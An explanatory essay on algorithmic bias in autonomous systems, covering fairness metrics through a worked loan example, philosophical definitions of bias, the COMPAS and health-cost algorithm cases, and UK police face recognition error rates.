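# Bias in Autonomous Systems and the Standards for Judging It

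## Autonomous systems, bias and the question of the standard

Algorithmic bias occurs when a computer system's outputs depart systematically from some benchmark, usually in a way that leaves one group of people worse off than another. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers study it in facial recognition programs, self-driving cars, general-purpose AI models and software that scores loan applicants. They often agree on what a given system does but disagree about the standard, meaning the statistical, moral, legal or social benchmark against which to compare its behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers have several definitions of fairness and no consensus on any of them.

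*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025), a paper in the journal *Bioethics*, describes a bank that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Members of an ethnic minority, group B, get loans less often than members of the dominant group, which adds to the wealth gap between them. The disparity disappears once analysts control for income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on those measures because they face discrimination in schools, housing and work, and as a result they are less likely to repay. People who agree on all the bank's data can still disagree about whether the algorithm is biased. Some see no bias because the algorithm assesses repayment accurately. Others see bias, either because the lending deepens an objectionable inequality or because injustice has already shaped the applicants' chances of repaying.

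### What makes a system autonomous

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects actions or makes decisions in changing conditions without a person directing each step. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) ties autonomy to the capacity to adapt to new and often ill-defined surroundings. A driverless car qualifies, and so does a loan algorithm if the bank lets its output decide the application. A risk score that a judge reads before setting bail narrowly fails to qualify, because the judge still makes the decision.

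Bias matters more when nobody checks each decision. A loan officer who notices that the software keeps turning down sound applicants from one neighbourhood can ask why and overrule it. Without the officer, the same error recurs in every similar application until someone reviews the records. Danks and London make this point about missing human checks and add that bias sometimes lies in how a system reaches a decision and leaves no clear trace in the outcomes. If users cannot follow the system's workings, even someone assigned to watch for this kind of bias may miss it. Human decision-makers are not a safe default either. Part of the appeal of autonomous systems is that they lack certain human failings (a self-driving car cannot fall asleep), and a loan officer can bring prejudices that no software has.

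### Predictions against outcomes

Most of the statistical vocabulary comes from systems that predict something about people and then help allocate a benefit or a burden. A small invented example is enough to define all of it. Suppose the bank's model gives each applicant a risk score of either 0.6 or 0.1, which is the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The model flags everyone who scores 0.6, and the bank's policy is to refuse them. For a trial period, however, the bank lends to all applicants, 100 from each group, and records who repays.

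| Prediction and outcome | Group A (dominant) | Group B (minority) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 0.6), defaulted | 12 | 36 |
| Flagged (score 0.6), repaid | 8 | 24 |
| Cleared (score 0.1), defaulted | 8 | 4 |
| Cleared (score 0.1), repaid | 72 | 36 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait being predicted. Here the trait is default, and the base rate is 20% in A and 40% in B. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision. Under the bank's policy, the selection rate for refusal would be 20% in A and 60% in B. Some people want selection rates to be equal, a requirement called statistical parity. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even an infallible predictor would violate it whenever base rates differ. In this example, such a predictor would flag 20 people in A and 40 in B.

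Predictive parity holds when people flagged by the system are equally likely to have the trait, whichever group they belong to. The model meets this requirement, since 12 of the 20 flagged applicants in A defaulted and 36 of the 60 in B, or 60% in each group. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, the share of people with any given score who have the trait equals that score. The model meets this requirement too, since in both groups 60% of those who scored 0.6 defaulted and 10% of those who scored 0.1. Both requirements reflect the idea that a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it.

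The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system wrongly flags. The model flagged 8 of the 80 people in A who repaid, or 10%, and 24 of the 60 in B, or 40%. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom the system wrongly clears. The model cleared 8 of the 20 people in A who defaulted, or 40%, and 4 of the 40 in B, or 10%. Equalized odds holds when each rate is the same across groups. The model fails this standard, since a member of B who would repay is four times as likely to be refused as a member of A who would repay.

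These measures are easy to confuse because they count the same people but divide by different totals. In group A, the 8 applicants whom the model wrongly flagged are 40% of everyone it flagged and 10% of everyone who repaid.

Hedden adds that the definitions concern expected percentages, so a run of bad luck in one year's figures does not make a model unfair. He also separates predictions from the decisions people base on them, since a bank could put a perfectly fair score to a nefarious use. All these measures are attractive because an outsider can apply them without seeing inside the model, which may be a trade secret, but they do require data on outcomes. The example needed a trial period because a bank that turns away everyone its model flags never learns which of them would have repaid, so it cannot calculate its false positive rate from its loan book.

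### A short history

Worries about computers and unfairness predate all these measures. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces them to Joseph Weizenbaum and the philosopher Langdon Winner. Weizenbaum, who helped computerise banking in the 1950s, argued that the change let large institutions entrench existing hierarchies. In the 1970s, Winner attacked the idea that technology is a neutral tool. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the first widely used scheme for classifying bias in computer systems. It distinguished preexisting bias, which comes from social institutions, technical bias, which comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias, which arises in use. They counted a systematic error as bias only if it came with an unfair outcome.

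The present field grew out of a dispute that began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica called it biased because it wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, and other researchers found that defendants with the same score reoffended at roughly the same rate in each group. In the terms of the loan example, ProPublica compared false positive and false negative rates, while the tool's defenders looked at calibration. Computer scientists soon proved that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot in general be calibrated and also have equal error rates.

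The following year, Danks and London criticized how the word "bias" was used. They use it in an older, more neutral sense, for any deviation from a standard, and observe that the same thing can deviate from one standard and meet another. In the US figures they cite, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate from the makeup of the population. Whether either deviation is also a moral bias depends on the right moral baseline and on how people enter the profession, which the percentages do not show. Danks and London therefore consider a "bare accusation" of bias uninformative until the accuser names the norm, the size and source of the deviation, and the reason for objecting to it.

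That seems right, but ProPublica and Northpointe could each have stated a standard in full and still disagreed about which one should matter to courts.

### Four meanings of "context-dependent"

Danks and London hold that no single remedy fits every bias, and that anyone assessing a system has to know the ethical and legal norms in force where it operates. People often compress this sort of view into the slogan that bias depends on context. The slogan can express at least four claims:

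- (a) One principle gives different verdicts because the facts differ.
- (b) Different kinds of decision fall under different principles.
- (c) The right standard is whatever a society accepts.
- (d) The word "biased" shifts its meaning with the conversation.

A fixed standard applies to every system whatever its use or place, and someone who believes in one can accept (a) without conceding anything. Such a standard is a rule *S* that takes the facts about a system, *x*, and returns a verdict, *S*(*x*). When *x* changes, the verdict may change while *S* stays the same. Suppose the bank holds all its models to calibration within groups, and uses the model from the table in a second city. There, 45 of the 60 flagged applicants from B default instead of 36. A score of 0.6 now goes with a default rate of 75%, so the model fails the same standard it met in the first city. Similarly, a car designed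 for American roads would perform badly in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left, but explaining the fault doesn't require a separate British ethics of driving, because "keep to the side that other drivers expect" covers both countries.

Claim (b) goes further, because the rule itself changes with the kind of decision. Strictly, a standard is context-dependent only if its content, and not just its application, varies with purpose, setting, history or culture. A setting is the social practice in which people use a system, such as bail, hiring or traffic, including the practice's aims and rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of airports, which scan every passenger's bag although passengers do not all pose the same risk. Many people think the procedure is fair because it treats everyone the same, but few would want a bank to ignore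 differences in risk in the same way.

Stating (b) is difficult, however, because anyone can join the two principles into one long rule ("treat people alike at airports, and by risk at banks") and call the result fixed. The long rule is more than a list only if some deeper reason explains both halves. Perhaps scanning a bag takes little effort and missing a weapon could lead to great harm, while a bank that ignored risk would soon run out of money to lend. In that case, one general principle about weighing consequences explains both halves, and the example belongs under (a). If no such reason exists, (b) is true.

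Deeper principles also tend to be too general to decide anything. The maxim that like cases deserve like treatment applies everywhere, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. Defenders of COMPAS can say that defendants with the same score are alike, while critics can say that defendants who later behave the same way are alike.

Claim (c) concerns what makes a standard the right one, and (b) does not imply it. A person can consistently accept (b) and reject (c) by holding that, in every society, lending should be based on calibrated risk and emergency care on medical need. If a country allotted emergency care by wealth and its citizens approved, this person would say the citizens were mistaken. Claim (c) does not imply (b) either, since a society might accept a single principle for every decision.

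American credit law shows how much supporters of (c) would have to accept. Disparate-impact liability lets people challenge a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harms a protected group and has no legitimate justification. Federal credit regulation recognized such challenges from 1977 until the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau declared, in its rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that the statute does not authorize them. New Jersey had already adopted its own disparate-impact rules covering lending, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD With Broad Reach* (2025). The same loan model can therefore face different legal tests under federal and state law, and the federal test can change even if the model doesn't.

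This is ordinary for law but harder to believe as an account of what is fair. It is also not clear what American society accepts, since the federal proposal drew about 64,500 comments and the final rule drew a lawsuit. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from lawyers for the plaintiffs, insists that the old protections matter as much now as they did in the 1970s. Someone who thinks so is treating the standard as more than the rule currently in force. Danks and London need not disagree. They advise designers to learn the local norms and observe that societies differ in their values, but neither point implies that acceptance makes a norm correct.

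Claim (d) is about language. In the neutral sense, bias is a systematic departure from a standard, whether or not it is bad. In the critical sense, it is a departure that counts against the system. A statistician who calls the loan model biased because its false positive rates differ, and a regulator who calls it unbiased because the difference seems unobjectionable, may fully agree about the model. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* warns that listeners easily hear the critical sense when a speaker intends only the neutral one, and a one-sentence definition usually clears that up. But a definition cannot settle whether different principles apply to lending and bail, or whether a society can be wrong about the principles it accepts.

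## What the word bias means

AI researchers use the word "bias" for several different things. Some mean that a system's outputs repeatedly err in the same way. Others mean that outcomes are unequal or unfair between social groups, and a broader usage includes the social conditions in which organizations build and use the system. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) distinguishes these meanings and reports that their variety makes it hard for researchers to discuss bias across the field. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of research, finds that few AI researchers use "bias" simply to mean prior knowledge, with no suggestion of harm.

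Philosophers have asked whether these uses have anything in common. A coin, a referee and a loan model can all be biased, but a definition broad enough to cover all three may also cover things that nobody would call biased. The four accounts below differ mainly over how much the word should cover and whether bias is bad by definition.

### Deviation from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London give the broadest definition of bias, which is any deviation from a standard. Each kind of standard therefore has its own kind of bias. An estimate that misses the true population value has a statistical bias, and a judgment that departs from a moral norm has a moral one. Designers can introduce a statistical bias on purpose to avoid a moral one. In Danks and London's hypothetical example, the designers of a program that allocates health care train it on data showing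 the distribution they consider right instead of the current one.

A larger deviation from an even split between men and women is not necessarily a greater wrong. In Danks and London's figures on women at work, speech pathology has too few men for an even split, by 47 percentage points, and aerospace engineering has too few women, by 42. Danks and London still think it reasonable to suspect discrimination more readily in engineering, because women have a history of facing it at work and men do not. They add that something unfair may also be keeping men out of speech pathology.

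In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a preprint from Morgan State University, Waters and Honenberger (2024) object that defining bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and a failed athletic tryout deviates from a performance standard, but nobody would call either biased. Requiring the deviation to be systematic, as statisticians do when they contrast bias with random scatter, would exclude a single theft but not the repeated thefts of a career burglar.

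A different worry concerns the standard itself. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) observes that even a definition this neutral involves the idea of a standard, and it cites a distinction between applying a standard unevenly and being biased in the choice of one. A fire service that admits only recruits over six feet tall could apply its rule consistently, and so show no bias by that rule, yet still keep out nearly all women. Danks and London can reasonably reply that the rule deviates from a moral standard about access to jobs, but someone then has to state and defend that standard.

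### Departure from a genuine norm

Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, gives a narrower account in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022). He treats bias, in the sense that implies criticism, as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. The norm may be moral (treat people with respect), epistemic (believe what the evidence supports) or practical.

A norm is genuine if people ought to follow it. Being widely accepted or statistically usual is not enough to make a practice a genuine norm. Suppose the officers at a bank have always refused applicants from a minority group out of custom. A new model that ignores group membership departs from this custom whenever it approves a deserving applicant from the group. On Kelly's account, the officers who follow the custom are biased, and the model is not biased for departing from it, because nobody ought to follow it.

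The departure also has to be systematic. Public Discourse's review of the book illustrates this with a criminal court, which aims to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. A court that occasionally convicts an innocent person because of faulty evidence has made mistakes. If the judge presumes that defendants of one race are guilty, the wrongful convictions form a pattern, and the court is biased.

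Kelly uses the account to explain why people on opposite sides of a dispute so often see bias in each other. Everyone takes their own norms to be genuine, so a person who follows a conflicting norm seems to be departing from a genuine one. In lending, for example, someone who thinks lenders should equalize false positive rates will see bias in a model that is calibrated but doesn't equalize them. If the model uses different cut-offs to equalize those rates, it will seem biased to someone who thinks applicants with the same risk should get the same decision. Neither person has to be ignorant or irrational. The account also helps explain what psychologists call the bias blind spot, the tendency of people to think they are less biased than others. People judge their own conduct by norms they already hold, and they usually find that it complies.

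Being biased in the critical sense is not always wrong. Public Discourse describes a basketball referee who learns that terrorists will murder his family unless he fixes a championship game. He ought to fix it, and his calls will still be biased. In the talk *Some Surprising Truths about Bias*, Kelly argues that rationality can also require a person to be biased, and that a social environment can make people biased even when their own thinking works perfectly.

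The idea of bias without faulty thinking is controversial. A critic writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews says that people who once believed the sun goes around the earth were mistaken but not biased, because they fitted their beliefs to the evidence they had. The disagreement is about whether accuracy is a genuine norm. If it is, a loan model that learns faithfully from misleading records is biased. If the only norm is to follow the evidence, the model has complied, and any fault lies in the records.

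Other objections concern systematic departures that do not seem to be biases. Kelly's own examples include people who always mispronounce certain words or make the same mistake in long division. The Notre Dame reviewer adds people who habitually commit a logical fallacy, such as reasoning that it must have rained because the street is wet and rain makes the street wet. The reviewer also describes a basketball referee who, whenever a defender moves into the path of the player with the ball, calls the foul on the player with the ball instead of the defender. He makes this mistake equally often for both teams, so he seems incompetent rather than biased, even though he departs systematically from the rules.

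Kelly replies that he is offering an explication, a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. An explication replaces a messy everyday concept with a clearer one that is more useful for theory, and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer answers that classing every habitual logical error as a bias is not a marginal departure. This seems right if the account consists only of the formula about genuine norms. But Kelly also observes that typical biases break a norm of symmetry, which requires people to treat like cases alike in the relevant respect. The referee treats the two teams alike, which explains the reluctance to call him biased.

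Some difficulty remains, because the referee could also be called biased in favour of defenders. Whether that description fits depends on whether we compare teams or positions on the court. Similarly, a statistician would call a loan model biased if it overstated everyone's risk of default by five percentage points, but a regulator comparing its errors for two ethnic groups might find no difference.

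### Assumptions that go beyond the evidence

Gabbrielle Johnson's *Varieties of Bias* (2024) sets out a functional account of bias, which Johnson and fellow philosopher Louise Antony have championed. It starts from the fact that the evidence available to any person or machine is compatible with more than one conclusion, a problem called underdetermination. On this account, biases are neither good nor bad in themselves. They are assumptions, not part of the evidence, that systematically narrow the options until a conclusion is possible.

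Johnson's main example is vision. The retina receives a flat image, which many different three-dimensional scenes could have produced. People looking at a drawing of shaded circles usually see some bulge outwards and others curve inwards, because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. The drawing is flat, so here the assumption produces an illusion, but outdoors it is usually right. A deep-sea animal lit by cracks in the sea floor would do better to assume that light comes from below.

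Computer scientists have a similar idea, called inductive bias. In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined it as any basis for choosing one generalization over another, apart from consistency with the training examples. An invented example shows why every learning program needs it. Suppose a program classifies loan applicants by whether they have savings, a steady job and a home of their own. These three yes-or-no facts give 2³ = 8 types of applicant, and therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that predict either default or repayment for each type. The training records cover five of the types, and applicants of the same type all had the same outcome. Only eight of the 256 rules fit the records perfectly, one for each way of assigning predictions to the three missing types. For any missing type, four of these rules predict default and four predict repayment, so the records alone give no reason to predict one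 over the other.

Suppose that, in the records, the types with steady jobs repaid and the types without them defaulted. If the programmers restrict the program to rules that use a single fact, the only rule that fits is that people with steady jobs repay, and the program can use it to classify everyone. This restriction is the program's inductive bias. Mitchell listed other useful grounds for choosing a generalization, including knowledge of the subject and analogy with things learned earlier.

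The argument shows that a learner needs some bias, but not that every bias helps. Waters and Honenberger point out that at least one generalization that fits the training data will get every new case wrong. In the loan example, one of the eight rules misclassifies all three missing types, and a program that adopted it would arguably do worse than one that made no predictions.

Johnson extends the account to social bias with the example of Mary, who applies to three graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator openly believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Another sincerely supports equality but finds Mary unsuitable for reasons that would not survive scrutiny. The third is a program trained on the records of past students who went on to successful careers, most of them men. All three go from the fact that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable. On the functional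 account they share a bias, even though only one of them holds a sexist belief. This is an advantage when the subject is software, since a program can be biased without having opinions about women.

Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that many typical biases do not involve underdetermination. An evaluator who ignores Mary's excellent mathematics grades seems to be an example, because the evidence clearly supports one conclusion. Johnson acknowledges a similar difficulty with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. One possible reply is that such habits evolved from capacities for dealing with uncertainty, but Johnson concedes that it is hard to identify the problems they evolved to solve. The reply is hard to test without those details.

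### The dispute over a neutral sense

The assumption that light comes from above is awkward for Kelly as well. Vision scientists discuss it as a bias, but it helps people see and breaks no obvious norm. A biased coin poses the same problem, since coins have no obligations. Kelly answers that the word also has a non-pejorative sense, in which a bias departs from some relevant symmetry without deserving criticism. A biased coin, for example, is more likely to land on one side than the other.

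On this view, treating like cases alike is sometimes not a genuine norm. Kelly gives the example of Buridan's ass, the donkey in a philosophical puzzle that stands midway between two identical bales of hay. If it insisted on treating them alike, it would starve. A donkey that always went left would have a systematic but sensible preference. Johnson thinks the two accounts converge here, because the donkey's preference settles a choice that the features of the bales leave open.

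In *Comments on Kelly* (2025), the Harvard philosopher Selim Berker argues that distinguishing two senses of "bias" does not save Kelly's account from counterexamples, and that the idea of a neutral, non-pejorative sense is itself suspect. Kelly replies that some non-evaluative uses of the word are not misuses. Statistical practice gives him some support, since a statistician may call an estimator biased and still recommend it.

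Berker's objection would still matter for Danks and London, who present their neutral meaning as an older sense of the word. If ordinary speakers have no such sense, "bias" as deviation is a technical term, and people who take the word as an accusation understand its ordinary meaning correctly. The accusation can matter in practice. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that calling an algorithm biased in a policy debate can amount to a moral demand on other people.

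### Bias as broken symmetry

Waters and Honenberger develop Kelly's remarks about symmetry into a complete definition of bias as the violation of a "contextually relevant symmetry standard". Their preprint sorts most AI biases into three classes. An error bias is a mismatch between a model and the thing it represents. An inequality bias is a difference in how groups or data points are treated. A process bias is a gap between the way a system works and an ideal procedure, such as valid logic. One case can belong to several classes. For example, a hotel concierge might notice that many guests have medical licences, recall that all practising doctors have them, and conclude that these guests are practising doctors, when most are researchers attending a pharmaceutical conference. The inference is invalid, which is a process bias, and the belief is false, which is an error bias.

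In the published version, *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), asymmetry alone now makes something a bias, and error, unfairness and faulty process are now the main reasons for finding a bias unacceptable. If a model that predicts prostate cancer has a higher false positive rate for men than for women, Waters and Honenberger see no need to do anything about it. But they object to a language model that associates "doctor" more strongly with "male" than with "female".

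Even an error bias can be useful. Leaving aside noise in the data, a model's average squared error equals the square of its bias plus its variance, where variance measures how much its predictions differ from one training sample to another. Suppose one model has no bias and a variance of 9, while another has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Their average squared errors are 9 and 1² + 4 = 5, so the biased model is more accurate. Waters and Honenberger add that a model with the same low variance and less bias would generally be better still. The bias helps only by reducing variance, and a badly chosen one can add more error than it removes.

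Defining bias as broken symmetry may include too much, because Waters and Honenberger also count a mismatch between a representation and its target as a broken symmetry. If symmetry only meant treating like cases alike, the definition would exclude the burglar, who need not treat like cases differently, and the incompetent referee, who is even-handed between teams. But the referee's calls fail to match what happened on the court, and someone who pronounces "Gödel" as "girdle" (Johnson's example) fails to match the correct sound. Even burglary could be described as a mismatch between conduct and law. If all of these are asymmetries, "symmetry" means little more than agreement with a standard, and the definition is close to the one that Waters and Honenberger criticized. Only the requirement that the symmetry be contextually relevant excludes such cases, and people who disagree about bias will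 often disagree about relevance.

### From definitions to standards

Three of the four accounts treat bias as relative to a standard, but this does not imply that the standard varies with context. Kitchen scales, for example, are all accurate or inaccurate relative to the same kilogram. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a paper on AI design, comes close to inferring that standards must vary. It describes bias as deviation from a reference standard, such as a data distribution or a normative expectation, and concludes that bias is context-sensitive because what looks like bias in one setting may be intentional in another. That conclusion may be true, but it does not follow from the definition.

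A system is biased if it departs systematically from a standard. People who think the standard is the same for every system can accept this definition, and so can people who think it changes with the setting. They disagree about what lenders, judges or drivers owe to other people. The definition doesn't address that question, so it can't show which view is right.

One system can meet one standard and fail another, as the bank's loan model did. This shows that there is more than one standard to choose from, but the right choice could still be the same everywhere.

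On Kelly's account, acceptance does not make a norm genuine, so a society cannot make a lending practice unbiased by approving of it. People with conflicting norms will see bias in each other, but they are not necessarily both right. The account leaves open whether genuine norms differ between roles and settings. Kelly gives the example of Frieda, who is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime.

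Public Discourse offers a similar pair of cases. A mother at a swimming pool can save only one of two drowning children, and she lets her own daughter drown because the other child has better prospects. Most people would think her callous, but they would not say the same of a lifeguard who made that choice, because a lifeguard's job is to protect all the swimmers impartially. This could mean that parents and lifeguards fall under different principles. It could also mean that they have different responsibilities under the same principle, which is that people should meet the responsibilities they have taken on.

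The functional account has no direct bearing on the choice, because it requires a standard only to evaluate a bias, not to identify one. Johnson's deep-sea animal shows that the evaluation can change even when the standard does not. The standard is accurate vision both on land and on the sea floor, but the assumption about light that helps an animal see accurately on land would fail on the sea floor.

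Waters and Honenberger seem to favour context-dependence most, since they include context in the definition and recommend different statistical measures for different uses. Yet some of their judgments fit a fixed standard equally well. They accept unequal false positive rates between men and women in predicting prostate cancer but reject them between Black and white defendants in predicting reoffending. A single rule against unfair inequality could support both judgments, because women have no prostate and so the difference between the sexes is not unfair.

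## How bias enters an autonomous system

Bias can come from a decision designers make before they collect any data, from the data, or from how people use the finished system. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London describe five routes: training data, the use of information, processing, transfer to a new context, and misinterpretation of outputs. They do not claim that the list is exhaustive, and it leaves out designers' first decision, which is what the system should predict.

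### Choosing what to predict

*Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) uses the example of a university that builds a model of "student success" to guide admissions or mentoring. Success could mean good grades, respect from other students or a high salary after graduation, but a learning program has to be trained on something measurable. Developers call the quantity they choose the target variable.

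Suppose minority students face extra difficulties in their first year and have largely overcome them by the second. A university that admits applicants by predicted first-year grades will turn away more minority students than one that uses predicted second-year grades, even if both models predict their targets equally well. But the first-year model will benefit minority students if the university uses it to decide who gets extra support, because students with low predictions then get help. Anyone who calls the model biased therefore has to say how the university uses the predictions.

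The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that was typical of the industry and affected millions of people. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The scores understated Black patients' needs because the algorithm predicted the cost of care, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care.

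Two hypothetical patients have equally severe diabetes. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. If the hospital offers additional help to everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000, a model that predicts costs perfectly will select only the first patient. The model meets the standard of predicting cost accurately but fails the standard of directing help according to medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the racial disparity would raise Black patients' share of the additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

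Evidence about patients' health that did not depend on spending revealed the algorithm's bias. If the hospital had kept only billing records, the algorithm would have looked accurate for everyone.

Even when developers choose a sensible target, they may measure it in a biased way, which is called label bias. Suppose the university's records of success include teachers' informal impressions, and the teachers underrate some students. The model will learn to predict those low ratings. Fazelpour and Danks note that this can happen even when these students perform as well as the others, so label bias can create a disparity where none existed. Testing the model against the same records will not reveal the bias, because its predictions match the teachers' ratings.

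Even a well-measured target may cover only part of what an institution wants. For example, a model that identifies individual students at risk of low grades provides no information about the diversity of the student body, which a university may also care about.

### Training data

Danks and London imagine a company that wants to sell a driverless car throughout the United States but trains it only in Pittsburgh. The car could learn local customs as if they were general rules. Pittsburgh drivers, for example, often let the first car waiting to turn left go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light turns green. A car that turned left this way in Houston could cause a crash.

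The car may have no statistical bias relative to traffic in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to traffic in the whole country, which is the relevant comparison because the company intends to sell it nationwide. The company could remove the bias without retraining the car if it offered the car only in Pittsburgh and kept the cars there.

Data about people can be unrepresentative in less obvious ways. If the university measures students' need for support by handing out questionnaires at the counselling service, it will learn little about students who never go there. A developer who trains face recognition software on pictures of celebrities will probably get worse results for groups with few celebrities. In both examples the sample differs from the population the system will serve, and more representative data would help.

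More data would not help if the records accurately describe an unfair situation, as the bank's loan records did. Fazelpour and Danks consider a university where racism makes minority students less likely to succeed. A model trained on complete and correct records will predict lower success for those students, and that prediction counts as biased only under a moral standard.

### Which information the system uses

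A system can also be biased because it uses information it should ignore or leaves out information it should use. Danks and London point out that the law may forbid using a variable that improves prediction. The developer then has to depart from either the legal standard, by using the variable, or the statistical standard, by leaving it out.

Removing the forbidden variable often fails to remove its influence. American zip codes correlate with race, so a program that receives no data on race can still reproduce much the same pattern from addresses. Fazelpour and Danks add that learning algorithms often give most weight to whatever predicts well for the largest group. A program that cannot tell groups apart may therefore serve a small group badly.

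The hardest case Danks and London describe is a hiring program that uses sex as a stand-in for another trait. Sex is normally irrelevant to how well someone does a job, but suppose it correlates with some trait T that does affect performance. Employers could use T without moral objection, but it is hard to measure. Danks and London say they have no definite answer on whether the program may use sex instead.

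Suppose 60% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants have T. A program given only an applicant's sex will estimate a 60% chance of T for every man and a 20% chance for every woman. These estimates are calibrated, and they are better than assuming the same chance for everyone. But the program will rank a woman who has T below a man who lacks it, when measuring T directly would put her above him. So using sex as a stand-in for T can be objectionable even if using T itself is not, because failing to measure T puts people like her, who differ from most of their group, at a disadvantage. An employer who could measure T with an expensive test would also have to justify disadvantaging these applicants to save money.

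### Biased processing

Developers often introduce bias into a system's calculations on purpose. Danks and London give the example of a statistically biased estimator, a method whose estimates are too high or too low on average. Developers accept the bias in return for lower variance, an exchange statisticians call the bias-variance trade-off.

Suppose a driverless bus has to estimate how long passengers need to board at each stop. The average across the network is 10 seconds. At one stop the true average is 12 seconds, and individual boarding times have a variance of 36. The bus has recorded four boarding times there. Their average is an unbiased estimate with a variance of 36 ÷ 4 = 9. The bus could instead use the midpoint between that average and the network's 10 seconds. The midpoint averages 11 seconds, so its bias is −1, but halving the influence of the sample cuts the variance to a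 quarter, or 2.25. The average squared error is therefore 9 for the unbiased method and (−1)² + 2.25 = 3.25 for the biased one.

The midpoint method's advantage disappears as data accumulate. After 100 passengers, its average squared error is 1 + 0.09 = 1.09, compared with 0.36 for the unbiased method. A well-designed program would therefore rely less on the network average as it gathered more observations.

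The midpoint method also does badly at unusual stops. Outside a care home, where boarding takes 20 seconds on average, its estimates average 15 seconds. With four observations and the same variance as before, its average squared error there is 25 + 2.25 = 27.25, about three times that of the unbiased method. In a district with one such stop and nine ordinary ones, the midpoint method still has the lower average squared error overall, 5.65 against 9. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would adopt it, and the doors would tend to close too early on the slowest passengers. The bias improves the system if the standard is overall error, but makes it worse if the standard is that the bus must serve all its passengers adequately.

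Danks and London's other example is a module that overrides a system's choices on moral grounds. An autonomous weapon might have a regulator that stops it from firing at apparent enemies near a UNESCO-protected historical site. It then makes different decisions from a weapon without the regulator, and it may complete fewer missions. The estimator's bias makes it better at its own task, whereas the regulator makes the weapon worse at its military task for moral reasons. Danks and London call both systems biased in the neutral sense and object to neither.

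### New settings and misread outputs

A system can work well in the setting it was designed for and fail in another. Danks and London describe an autonomous health-care system designed for a research hospital but used in a rural clinic. Its predictions will probably be less accurate there because the patients are different. If it also allocates care as though the clinic had the hospital's resources, its decisions may be morally wrong for the clinic.

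The line between a transfer problem, where a system is used outside the setting it was designed for, and a training data problem is thin. If an American self-driving car drives on the right in Britain, it has a transfer problem if the company designed it for the United States and a training data problem if the company designed it for the world. The difference matters mainly for deciding who should have acted differently, which is whoever took the car abroad in the first case and the developer in the second.

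The setting can also change while the system stays in the same place. Fazelpour and Danks observe that decisions about student support this year affect which students succeed next year, and so the data the university relies on. Students may also respond to the rules. If support goes only to those below a certain grade average, a student just above it has a reason to get lower grades.

The last route to bias that Danks and London describe is misinterpretation, in which the user misunderstands what a correct output means. Their example is a surveillance system that directs its cameras according to each person's "surveillance value". This number could represent uncertainty about who the person is, the probability that the person is doing something suspicious, or similarity to known offenders. Suppose it represents uncertainty, but the camera controller treats it as a probability of wrongdoing.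 The cameras will then follow some people, such as recent immigrants, only because the database has little information about them.

Users can also easily mistake a prediction for a causal claim. A model may accurately predict that students who take advanced classes are more likely to succeed, but Fazelpour and Danks warn against moving every student in remedial classes into advanced ones. Users who wrongly assume that the move would make those students succeed could harm the ones who most need help.

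### Police face recognition in the United Kingdom

British police use face recognition to identify people in images from sources such as security cameras and phones. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month against about 19 million photographs of people police have detained. The software scores the similarity between the image and each photograph and returns candidates that score above a match threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the software miss more true ones.

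The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of this software, which is made by Cognitec. The laboratory took pictures of 401 volunteers, all actors, extras or police cadets, and searched for matches among about 180,000 photographs, divided roughly equally among Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches the database contained a photograph of the person, and in 3,914 it did not, so any match was false. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

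| Match threshold | Correct match found, all groups | False match, white | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
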